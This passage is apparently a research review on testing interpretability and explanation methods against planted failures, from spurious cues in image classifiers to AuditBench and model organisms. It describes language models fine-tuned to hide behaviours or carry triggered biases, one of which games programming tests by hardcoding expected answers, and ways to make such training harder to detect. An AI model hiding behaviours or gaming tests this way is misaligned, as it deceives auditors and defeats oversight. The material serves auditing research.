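In most of these tests, the researchers knew the cue and checked whether the explanation revealed it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested whether explanations would help someone who didn't know the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

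To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they took images without it that the model had not assigned to the tied class, and added the cue. The share that then moved to that class is the model's spurious score. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They then asked three questions about the heatmaps:

- If the model relies on the cue and the image contains it, does the heatmap match an ideal one that highlights only the cue?
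- If the image doesn't contain the cue, do the two models' heatmaps look alike? If so, the user gets no warning.
- If the image contains the cue but the model doesn't rely on it, does the heatmap still look as if it did? If so, it is a false alarm.

They measured similarity with SSIM, a standard score for how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays with the tag:

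| Method | Spurious model, compared with the ideal heatmap | Normal model, compared with the same ideal heatmap | The two models compared, without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The methods found the tag fairly well when it was present, but they also highlighted it for models that didn't use it. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps matched the ideal better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious model (0.71). All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

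Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last column that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. The numbers support this well only for Guided Backpropagation. For the other three methods, the two models' heatmaps did differ, with only weak similarity between them. But two normal models might differ just as much because of their random starting values, and the table doesn't include that comparison. Users also rarely have a normal model to compare with. The conclusion is probably right, but this measure alone doesn't establish it.

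TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. A user who didn't think to test for a tag would therefore have had no warning.

The training-example explanations ranked training images by their influence on a simpler model that imitated the network. For the spurious model, images with the cue became more common at the top of the list when the test image contained the cue. Here too, the user has to know which test image to pick. Most of the top images may also come from the correct class, which can make a spurious model look trustworthy.

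They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible spurious cues. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
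| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV's scores rejected the spurious model. Among people who hadn't been told about the cues, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating by a point to 3, which is neither a recommendation nor a rejection. Training examples did not change how people rated the two models.

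### Searching thousands of concepts

One response to this problem is to test so many concepts that the user doesn't have to guess the right one. Visual concept ranking, the method of Janizek and colleagues, tests about 20,000 common English words plus medical terms. It applies to models that take in images and write text:

1. A CLIP-like model scores how well each of a few hundred images matches each word.
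2. For every word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the internal activity of the model under study. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v.
3. The method measures how fast the log-probability S of a chosen answer, such as "malignant", rises in that direction. It averages this over the N images: (1/N) Σ ∇S(aᵢ) · v.
4. It repeats the process on random resamples of the images and keeps the words whose scores are significantly different from zero, with a correction for the number of words.

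The researchers first checked the method on drawn images with eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. They fine-tuned a small open model, OpenFlamingo-4B, with each feature tied to the label at five strengths. They then changed the feature in the images and measured the effect on the model's answer. The overall correlation between this effect and the method's score was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed on the two that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom), which heatmaps are better suited to.

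For two of the six successful pairs, the words the researchers expected to work didn't give significant scores, so they used others, such as "loops" for empty shapes. The results therefore look slightly better than they would to a user who doesn't know the answer.

A second check used images that paired a feature with the opposite label from the one in training. The method gave the correct direction of the feature's effect in 92 percent of 60 cases, compared with 18 percent for a method based only on correlations between images and the model's answers. This is strong evidence for examining the model's internal activity when the available images differ from the training data.

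The researchers then studied how OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct judges photographs of skin lesions. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for patients with lighter skin. The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple discoloration of the skin. The images that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink, which doctors use to mark lesions for biopsy. With worked examples in the prompt, these words remained important for darker skin but not for lighter skin.

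To test this, Janizek and colleagues added purple dots to generated images of skin. As predicted, the dots affected the model's answers for both groups when it was given no worked examples, but only for darker skin when it was given them. The method had therefore pointed to a real cue that the researchers had not chosen in advance. However, a person still had to look at the images and realise that "tattoo" meant ink. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, which companies that offer models only through an online service don't provide.

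## Whether explanations help people find the planted failure

An explanation can match the planted failure and still not help anyone find it, because a person has to recognise a pattern in the explanation and conclude that something is wrong with the model. Scores such as precision-at-10 or a heatmap's overlap with a watermark don't measure whether people can do this.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery methods help people find a network's failures. They trained a network on COCO photographs without planting a failure. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs, selected by the slice discovery methods Domino or PlaneSpot or drawn at random from the network's errors, without telling them which. The students described where they thought the network failed, for example on "broccoli on pizza". The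 researchers collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

The students were right 73 percent of the time with Domino, 49 percent with PlaneSpot and 35 percent with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was clearly statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted COCO slices than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' tests, but nothing here suggests that this helped users. Natural failures may differ from planted ones.

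Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select photographs the network got wrong, so a group can look coherent even if the network usually does well on similar photographs. The three students who saw each group all described the same thing for only a quarter of the groups.

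### How to build a study with people

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, list four tasks that earlier studies had used:

- say what is wrong with a model and whether to trust it
- choose between a sound model and a faulty one
- improve a faulty model, scored by how much its accuracy rises
- find the training examples that the researchers altered

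Each has a right answer because the researchers caused the failure themselves.

The study should include models without the planted failure, since otherwise a participant who distrusts every model would get a perfect score. It also needs a group that sees the model's predictions without explanations, because the predictions alone may reveal the failure. Furby et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, made both comparisons. They had eight groups of lay people, four working with an accurate model and four with an inaccurate one. In each set of four, one group got no explanations.

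*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds a control group that sees a heatmap marking whatever stands out in the photograph, independently of the model. This tests whether people do better simply because an extra picture makes them pay more attention. The husky and wolf experiment had no such control.

The explanation must also be necessary for the task. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who can check a model's answer themselves don't need an explanation.

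### The 2020 debugging study

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues sorted faults by where they enter: the training data, the model itself or the inputs at test time. They first tested heatmaps on each kind without human participants:

| Source of the fault | What the researchers did | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
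| Data | Flipped 10 percent of the labels | Heatmaps of mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Model | Replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer | Several methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed |
| Test input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | Heatmaps often looked similar to those of a clothing model, but most methods ranked the pixels very differently |

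The tests of data faults used 10,000 photographs, half of birds and half of dogs. The network trained on photographs with altered backgrounds of sky or bamboo was 97 percent accurate on pictures of those backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use the background. For 13 of 15 heatmap methods, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the background.

The study with people used a different network, which sorted dogs into ten breeds. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and over 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. They acted as testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model, and gave a reason.

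Besides the normal model, there were four faulty conditions: a model trained on random labels, one with a random last layer, one shown breeds it had never seen, and one that had learned to use backgrounds. For the last of these, the researchers had given each breed its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles. The median ratings for this model and the normal one were:

| Heatmap method | Normal model | Model trained on tied backgrounds |
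|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Participants firmly rejected the other three faulty conditions, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely on predictions more than on heatmaps. These participants did, but the design gave them little reason to do otherwise. For the study with people, the researchers randomised all the training labels instead of 10 percent, so anyone who knew the breeds could see that the model was bad. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

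The model trained on tied backgrounds is the more useful test, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and participants could learn little about the flaw from its predictions. Most participants said that its heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower than for the normal model. These results are more favorable to heatmaps than the paper's conclusion suggests. However, every participant saw heatmaps, so some of the drop could have come from the photographs themselves, since a beagle in a canyon looks odd even without an explanation. The group's 2022 study added participants who saw no explanations.

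Integrated Gradients matched the ideal heatmap best of all 15 methods on the birds and dogs. Yet participants who saw its heatmaps rated the model trained on tied backgrounds higher on average (3.05) than the normal model (2.81). The results come from different networks, but they are a good reason not to treat a close match to the ideal heatmap as evidence that people will notice the failure.

### Choosing between a sound and a mislabelled classifier

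In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people to choose between two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses in photographs from Visual Genome. For the sound model, they used 3,400 photographs, half of them with a train or bus. For the faulty one, they filled the positive class entirely with cars, vans and trucks, so it learned to detect the wrong vehicles.

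The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions. Participants studied 32 example photographs with both models' predictions, then answered 15 questions. In some, they chose which model to install at a station, and in most, they judged which model was more likely to be right about a particular photograph.

Each of the seven settings had five to seven participants. One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), GradCAM (which highlights broad regions), or an artificial "oracle". The researchers drew the oracle's heatmaps by simple rules, so that the difference between the two models' heatmaps always revealed the right answer. Some participants saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others saw them with the questions too.

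| Heatmaps | Correct answers, heatmaps with examples only | Correct answers, heatmaps with questions too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

After correction for six comparisons, none of the six settings with heatmaps differed significantly from the one without. The closest to a significant difference was SmoothGrad's fall to 48.9 percent, which, if real, would mean that the heatmaps did harm. In another task, participants predicted whether blurring a large patch of a photograph would change the sound model's answer. Heatmaps made no significant difference to that either.

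The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real improvement of ten points, and Im and colleagues name the small sample as a major limitation. The uncertainty is probably larger than reported. The published margin of 9.7 points for the group without heatmaps matches what 90 independent answers would give, but those answers came from only six people, and answers from the same person tend to be correlated.

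The participants' own descriptions are more informative. Five of the 12 people who saw the oracle's heatmaps mentioned that one model wrongly reacted to cars, compared with one of the six without heatmaps and three of the 24 with real ones. In the blurring task, five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that if the model had found no train or bus, blurring didn't change its answer. Only three of the 24 with real heatmaps noticed this. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even in such a small sample. The heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to individual pictures and away from the overall pattern.

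### Replacing people with a trained algorithm

Studies with people are expensive, so most compare only a few explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which test methods on an algorithm, called an agent, first. The agent is a small neural network that gets the same information as a human participant and learns to answer the same question.

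One of their tests used a planted fault in census records, from which a model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000:

1. They draw a sample of the records. Half the time, they replace the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values.
2. They train an income model on the sample and compute explanations of its predictions for up to 1,000 people.
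3. They give these explanations to the agent as a single example, with the label 1 if they planted the fault and 0 if they didn't.
4. They repeat this with many samples, train the agent on some and test it on the rest.
5. They do the same for each explanation method, and for the model's predictions without explanations.

Another test was to predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. For comparison, the researchers gave both tasks to people recruited online, 20 for each type of information. They answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it. Guessing would be right about half the time. The table includes GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves explain its predictions.

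| Information | Planted fault: agent | Planted fault: people | Rising feature: agent | Rising feature: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 100% | 64.4% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The agent and the people agreed on which methods helped. SHAP and GAM were best for finding the planted fault, and LIME was best for the other task. In a third task, predicting a model's output, the agent also ranked LIME first, as people had in an earlier study.

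The agent's results agree with people's only on large differences. LIME raised the agent's accuracy on the planted fault by nearly nine points, but people who used it did no better than guessing. People were also far less accurate than the agent in every condition. Those given no explanations were right 40.7 percent of the time, which is oddly low because guessing should do better. Whatever misled them may therefore account for some of SHAP's advantage over that group.

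SimEvals are most useful for ruling methods out. If an agent can't find the fault after training on hundreds of labelled examples, the explanations probably contain little information about it. But an agent can also fail because it was poorly chosen. On the rising-feature task, an agent with a different algorithm learned nothing from LIME's explanations with 16 training examples, but was almost perfect with 64. An agent's success is weaker evidence that a method will help people, because people may be unable to use the information that the agent uses.

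Chen and colleagues also repeated the random-label condition from the 2020 debugging study. The agent recognised the fault over 95 percent of the time from photographs and predictions, but only 50 to 65 percent of the time from photographs and heatmaps. So the participants who ignored the heatmaps in that condition probably missed little useful information. The researchers couldn't recreate the background condition, where heatmaps had seemed to help, because the code was unavailable.

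### When people know that there is a fault

Participants in these studies often know whether something is wrong with the model, while a developer checking a new model doesn't. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) told participants that the models relied on spurious cues, gave wolves and snow as an example, and asked them to mark the spurious concepts. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 online workers read reports on classifiers trained with and without a planted gender bias, and rated how well each report reflected the presence or absence of bias. This tests whether a report is clear to someone already thinking about bias, but not whether they would have thought of it unprompted.

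A warning can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling a faulty model from a sound one. Suppose it raises the share who reject the faulty model from 50 to 80 percent and the share who reject the sound one from 30 to 60 percent. The gap between the two stays at 20 points. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, telling TCAV's users about possible cues had a similar effect, lowering the median rating of both models by one point.

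People may also notice a cue but not consider it a problem. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants didn't seem to care whether an explanation suggested that the AI had used the background of a scene.

### When the fault is too obvious

Researchers often plant extreme faults to give explanations the best chance of exposing them. Im and colleagues chose a wholly mislabelled class for this reason, and argue that heatmaps that fail on it are unlikely to help in harder cases. But extreme faults are also easier to see in the predictions, which weakens the argument because the explanation has less to add.

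An explanation that helps find an extreme fault may not help as much with a milder one. When Chen and colleagues altered the ages of 20 percent or more of the high earners, the agent found the fault every time with GAM. When they altered only 5 percent, it was right 58.7 percent of the time.

The choice of examples can also make the task too easy. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set, so that the word always appeared with a positive label. The model's accuracy on test reviews with the word fell to 47.5 percent, but fewer than 3.3 percent of reviews were affected. Someone who looks at 20 random reviews has at best an even chance of seeing at least one with the word, and about a 3 percent chance of seeing at least three. Participants who are shown only affected reviews skip most of this search.

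### AI agents as the users

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of human investigators, because a model can take the same test repeatedly, while people can't retake it once they know the answer.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 image models that each depend on a chosen attribute, and tested whether an agent could find it. One part of each model detects an object, and another lowers the score if the attribute is missing, for instance if a bird isn't on a beach. The agent guesses the attribute, generates or edits pictures to test its guess, and starts again if the results don't fit. It did better when it could start again than when it couldn't. But the agent's task was to find an attribute and every model had one, so the benchmark doesn't show how often it would report an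 attribute for a model that doesn't depend on one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 56 language models, each trained to hide one behaviour, and measured how often the agent identified the behaviour using different tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

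The researchers found that tools which reveal good evidence often don't help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered one useful tool, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it with false leads. Sometimes it saw the right evidence and drew no conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about coding puzzles.

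The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. So far the evidence is mixed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that an agent free to choose its own experiments did about as well as a system that made a single attempt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that current tools for examining a model's internals do not clearly help such agents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures tools by how much they improve an agent's results, and cautions that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

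## Planted behaviours and synthetic features in language models

The 56 models in AuditBench are model organisms, language models that researchers train to show a chosen behaviour in order to test tools for finding it. Researchers usually make them by training a finished model further on data that display the behaviour. In image classifiers, researchers also plant failures by leaving something out of the training data. They rarely do this with language models because it would mean training one from scratch, and the rest of the text often teaches the model much of what is missing.

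### Withholding text

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, trained small language models on 100 million words of English, with and without the rare construction in "a beautiful five days". For the version without it, they removed the 2,448 examples they found, about 0.02 percent of the utterances. They then tested whether the models rated each of about 2,000 new examples above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days".

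Models that had seen the construction got about 70 percent right, and those that hadn't got 47 percent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which treats the four comparisons as independent, but 47 percent is also well above the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five versions at random. The models apparently learned from related phrases. When the researchers also removed sentences like "a few days is all we need", in which a plural phrase takes a singular verb, the missing construction became 36.5 percent less likely on average.

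*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) uses the same design, which it calls filtered corpus training. One of its tests checks whether a model that has seen prepositional phrases only in objects can handle subjects that contain them.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much the remaining data can replace what is withheld. They trained models on chess games but left a chosen share of the replies to check out of the loss. The moves stayed in the text, but the models got no training in predicting them. Suppose the researchers keep a share f of these replies. Compared with a fully trained model that is equally good at the rest of chess, the odds that the model answers a check legally are multiplied by

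(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

where τ is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to what the replies themselves add. Early in training τ was about 0.15, so removing every reply cut the odds to 13 percent of their normal value, and keeping a tenth of them cut the odds to 22 percent. As the models improved, τ fell to about 0.015, which gives 1.5 percent and 11 percent. A failure planted in this way therefore gets stronger as the model gets better at everything else. The formula predicted the chess results closely, but it was less accurate for skills in other domains, such as Othello.

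The failure was also narrow. One model that had no training on replies to check put 48 percent of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. But when several replies were legal, its top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played in 64 percent of positions, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent by chance. An explanation that the model "can't play when in check" would be too broad, because it had learned which replies were good without learning that it had to reply.

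Failures of this kind are also easy to undo. Marosi and Antal removed most of the text about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the text, the model learned Rust from a small fraction of the data it would have needed if trained from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) released matched models of similar size, some trained on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The models were meant as a safeguard against misuse, but they could also be used to test explanation methods. Some of the filtered models were also trained on biology documents with deliberate errors, so researchers could check whether a method can tell missing knowledge from false knowledge.

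### Making and scoring a model organism

Further training is much cheaper, and it lets researchers plant behaviours that no gap in the data would produce. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. They choose a behaviour, often with a trigger, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military.
2. They write or collect training data. These can be chat transcripts that show the behaviour, documents such as news articles that describe or imply it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it.
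3. They train an existing model on these data. For pairs of answers, the usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.
4. They check on new prompts that the model shows the behaviour after the trigger and not otherwise. This corresponds to checking for a performance gap in image classifiers.
5. They give a tool's output to a person or an AI agent that doesn't know the behaviour, and compare the resulting description with the true one.

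Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. One tool that recovered it was the logit lens, which converts the model's activity at an intermediate layer into likely words as if it came from the last layer. Ordinary questioning also recovered the word, so the test didn't show that looking inside the model was necessary.

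In the last step, another language model usually grades the description, which adds some noise. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid this by scoring predictions instead. They train a model to answer yes or no, for example on whether to buy a car, by applying a random decision tree to ten named fields. An agent sees some of the model's decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. The researchers also know which fields the tree uses, so they can check whether a tool gives those fields high scores. They keep the tree out of the prompt so that a tool can't simply read it there.

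Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are unrealistic, but argue that a tool which fails in this simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument is convincing only if the planted behaviour is easier to find than a natural one, which depends on how researchers trained the model. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

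### Traces of narrow training

Model organisms can be unrealistically easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 of them with the models they came from. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had learned to give harmful advice on one subject, six kept a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from nothing but sequences of numbers. The method works as follows:

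1. Run both models on the same 10,000 web texts, which have nothing to do with the planted behaviour.
2. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), subtract the original model's activity h from the organism's, in the middle layer, and average over the texts. This gives δ = average of (h of the organism − h of the original).
3. Insert δ into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and record which words it predicts.
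4. Add a multiple of δ to the organism's activity while it answers everyday prompts, and compare the answers with its normal ones.

For the cat model, the third step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced an answer about "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism's training had been for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5:

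| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or higher | Grade of 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| No traces, 50 prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

For most organisms, a grade of 2 required only the general subject, such as cake baking. The traces therefore usually revealed the topic, but much less often the details. Even so, they should show nothing about cake baking five words into an unrelated web page.

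Minder and colleagues suggest that this trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activity that lay along δ with the original model's activity. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their own training data. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, which is expected if the trace comes from overfitting. In the third, the effect on web text was no larger than with randomly chosen differences in place of δ.

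Broad training, such as turning a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. A tool that detects behaviour planted by narrow training may therefore miss the same behaviour in a model that picked it up during normal development.

To reduce these traces, Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the training data. One web text for every ten training documents was enough to reduce the traces clearly. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces faded fastest. Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

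### Equal behaviour, different training

A weaker behaviour is harder to find, so part of the improvement from mixing could have come from weakening the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Model Organism Lottery* by making model organisms that show a behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways.

Researchers planted three harmless behaviours in two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used six training methods: transcripts, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh method was more realistic. Because OLMo's developers have published all its training data, the researchers could alter part of the original preference data and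 repeat that stage of training, instead of adding a new stage at the end.

The researchers then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of each behaviour showed it equally often after a trigger. On new prompts, nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the version with altered original data. Without a trigger, the behaviour appeared in 0.14 percent of answers on average. The main results exclude the submarine models trained on documents, because a reader could too often guess the behaviour from these models' ordinary answers.

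They also trained "students", which learned a behaviour only from an organism's answers. Student and teacher always came from different base models. The table shows how often an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right description:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
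| Direct training, altered original preference data | 10.8% |
| From the answers of a model trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| From the answers of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From the answers of a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

A developer who tested the oracle only on typical organisms could therefore report a success rate several times higher than one who tested it on organisms made with the more realistic method, even though the models behave alike. The ranking of the training methods also depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model, so no simple correction can make scores from different benchmarks comparable.

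These differences are unlikely to be noise, because the results hardly changed when Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on artificially generated examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on existing text, even though they mentioned submarines equally often.

Mixing in unrelated data was not a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues' result may therefore have come partly from weaker behaviour, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because in two of their three models the false facts weakened much less than the traces did. The two studies also used different tools for most of their tests and, apart from cake baking,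 different behaviours.

Most tools also did better when they could compare the organism with the model it came from. Developers of a new model often have no such model to compare against, so success is likely to be lower in practice. All these results come from very small models, and altering one stage of training still only approximates how unwanted behaviours arise.

### Damage to the rest of the model

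Training can also make an organism harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe two cake models that showed the planted behaviour equally often, about 71 percent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They argue that researchers should compare an organism with its original model in three respects:

- *Behaviour.* The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is there, and not when the researchers remove it.
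- *Capabilities.* It should do as well as the original on a general knowledge test and in conversation. For a specialised model, they also test knowledge of its field.
- *Naturalness.* Another language model should be unable to tell its written reasoning from the original's, and the activation differences of Minder and colleagues should not give away the training.

The scores are scaled so that 1 means "like the original". For example, if a judge identifies with accuracy d which model wrote a piece of reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. Guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0.

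Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the Pando organisms. The organisms scored 0.86 for conversation but 0.47 for natural reasoning, which means the judge was right about three times in four on reasoning. They had been trained to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. DPO training on the same decision rules repaired much of this damage.

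The researchers then repeated Pando's test with nine tools. The more an organism's knowledge and conversation had improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule. Among 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This weakens the argument that a tool which fails on a simple organism will fail on real models, since the tool may have failed because the training damaged the organism.

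### Planting biases about patients

Wang and colleagues also built model organisms with a more realistic failure. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases: choosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or a low dose if the patient is Asian. The patient's sex, age or race is a spurious cue, like the snow in the wolf photographs.

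For each bias, the researchers generated 1,500 training questions with the trigger, always paired with the biased answer, and 500 with another group, paired with the medically correct answer. In half of the questions with the trigger, the biased answer was also medically correct. If it were always correct, the model would only learn to answer correctly, and if it never were, the model would lose too much medical knowledge. They trained only the choice of answer, so any reasoning the model wrote in the tests was its own. They measured each bias on 50 questions with the trigger and 50 without it, so the margin of error is over ten percentage points.

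Among the many versions that learned the biases well enough to count, DPO preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where the original model scores 1. Mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because it changed the style. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the reasoning came as bullet points, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model. Even without mixing, the biased models had almost no readable activation differences to fix. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason to do it.

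Their alternative is to move the trained model part of the way back towards the original. If W₀ stands for the original model's parameters and W₁ for the biased model's, the new parameters are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

At q = 0.8, one model with the age bias was as biased as before. Lowering q further, which moves the model closer to the original, raised its medical score from 0.82 to as much as 0.97, but at q = 0.6 or lower the bias was too weak to count. This method needs no extra training, so researchers can easily try several values of q.

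An agent then investigated 163 biased models. It saw ten examples of each model's answers, could ask the model questions, and in some runs could also use a tool. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools tested helped with race, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the average grade for age by 0.21 on the five-point scale.

Without tools, agents' success at finding a bias correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned that bias in its written reasoning. When biases are compared, one may therefore be easier to find simply because the model mentions it more. The audit included no unbiased models, so it gives no false alarm rate.

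Wang and colleagues conclude that their checks predict how much a tool reveals, but the direction of the effect was inconsistent. One tool revealed more about models with the race bias if they had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less about models with the gender bias if they had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). Someone studying a new behaviour couldn't know which direction to expect. Many of the 163 models are also the same trained model with different values of q, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The checks are still worth running, because a model that can't hold a conversation doesn't represent the models people use well.

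### Sparse autoencoders and data with known features

One of the tools in these audits was the sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features. In a simple version, it takes the activity a, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, computes the strength f of each feature, and then uses these strengths to rebuild the activity:

f = ReLU(W₁(a − b) + c)

â = W₂f + b

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training looks for the W₁, W₂, b and c that minimise

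‖a − â‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many features)

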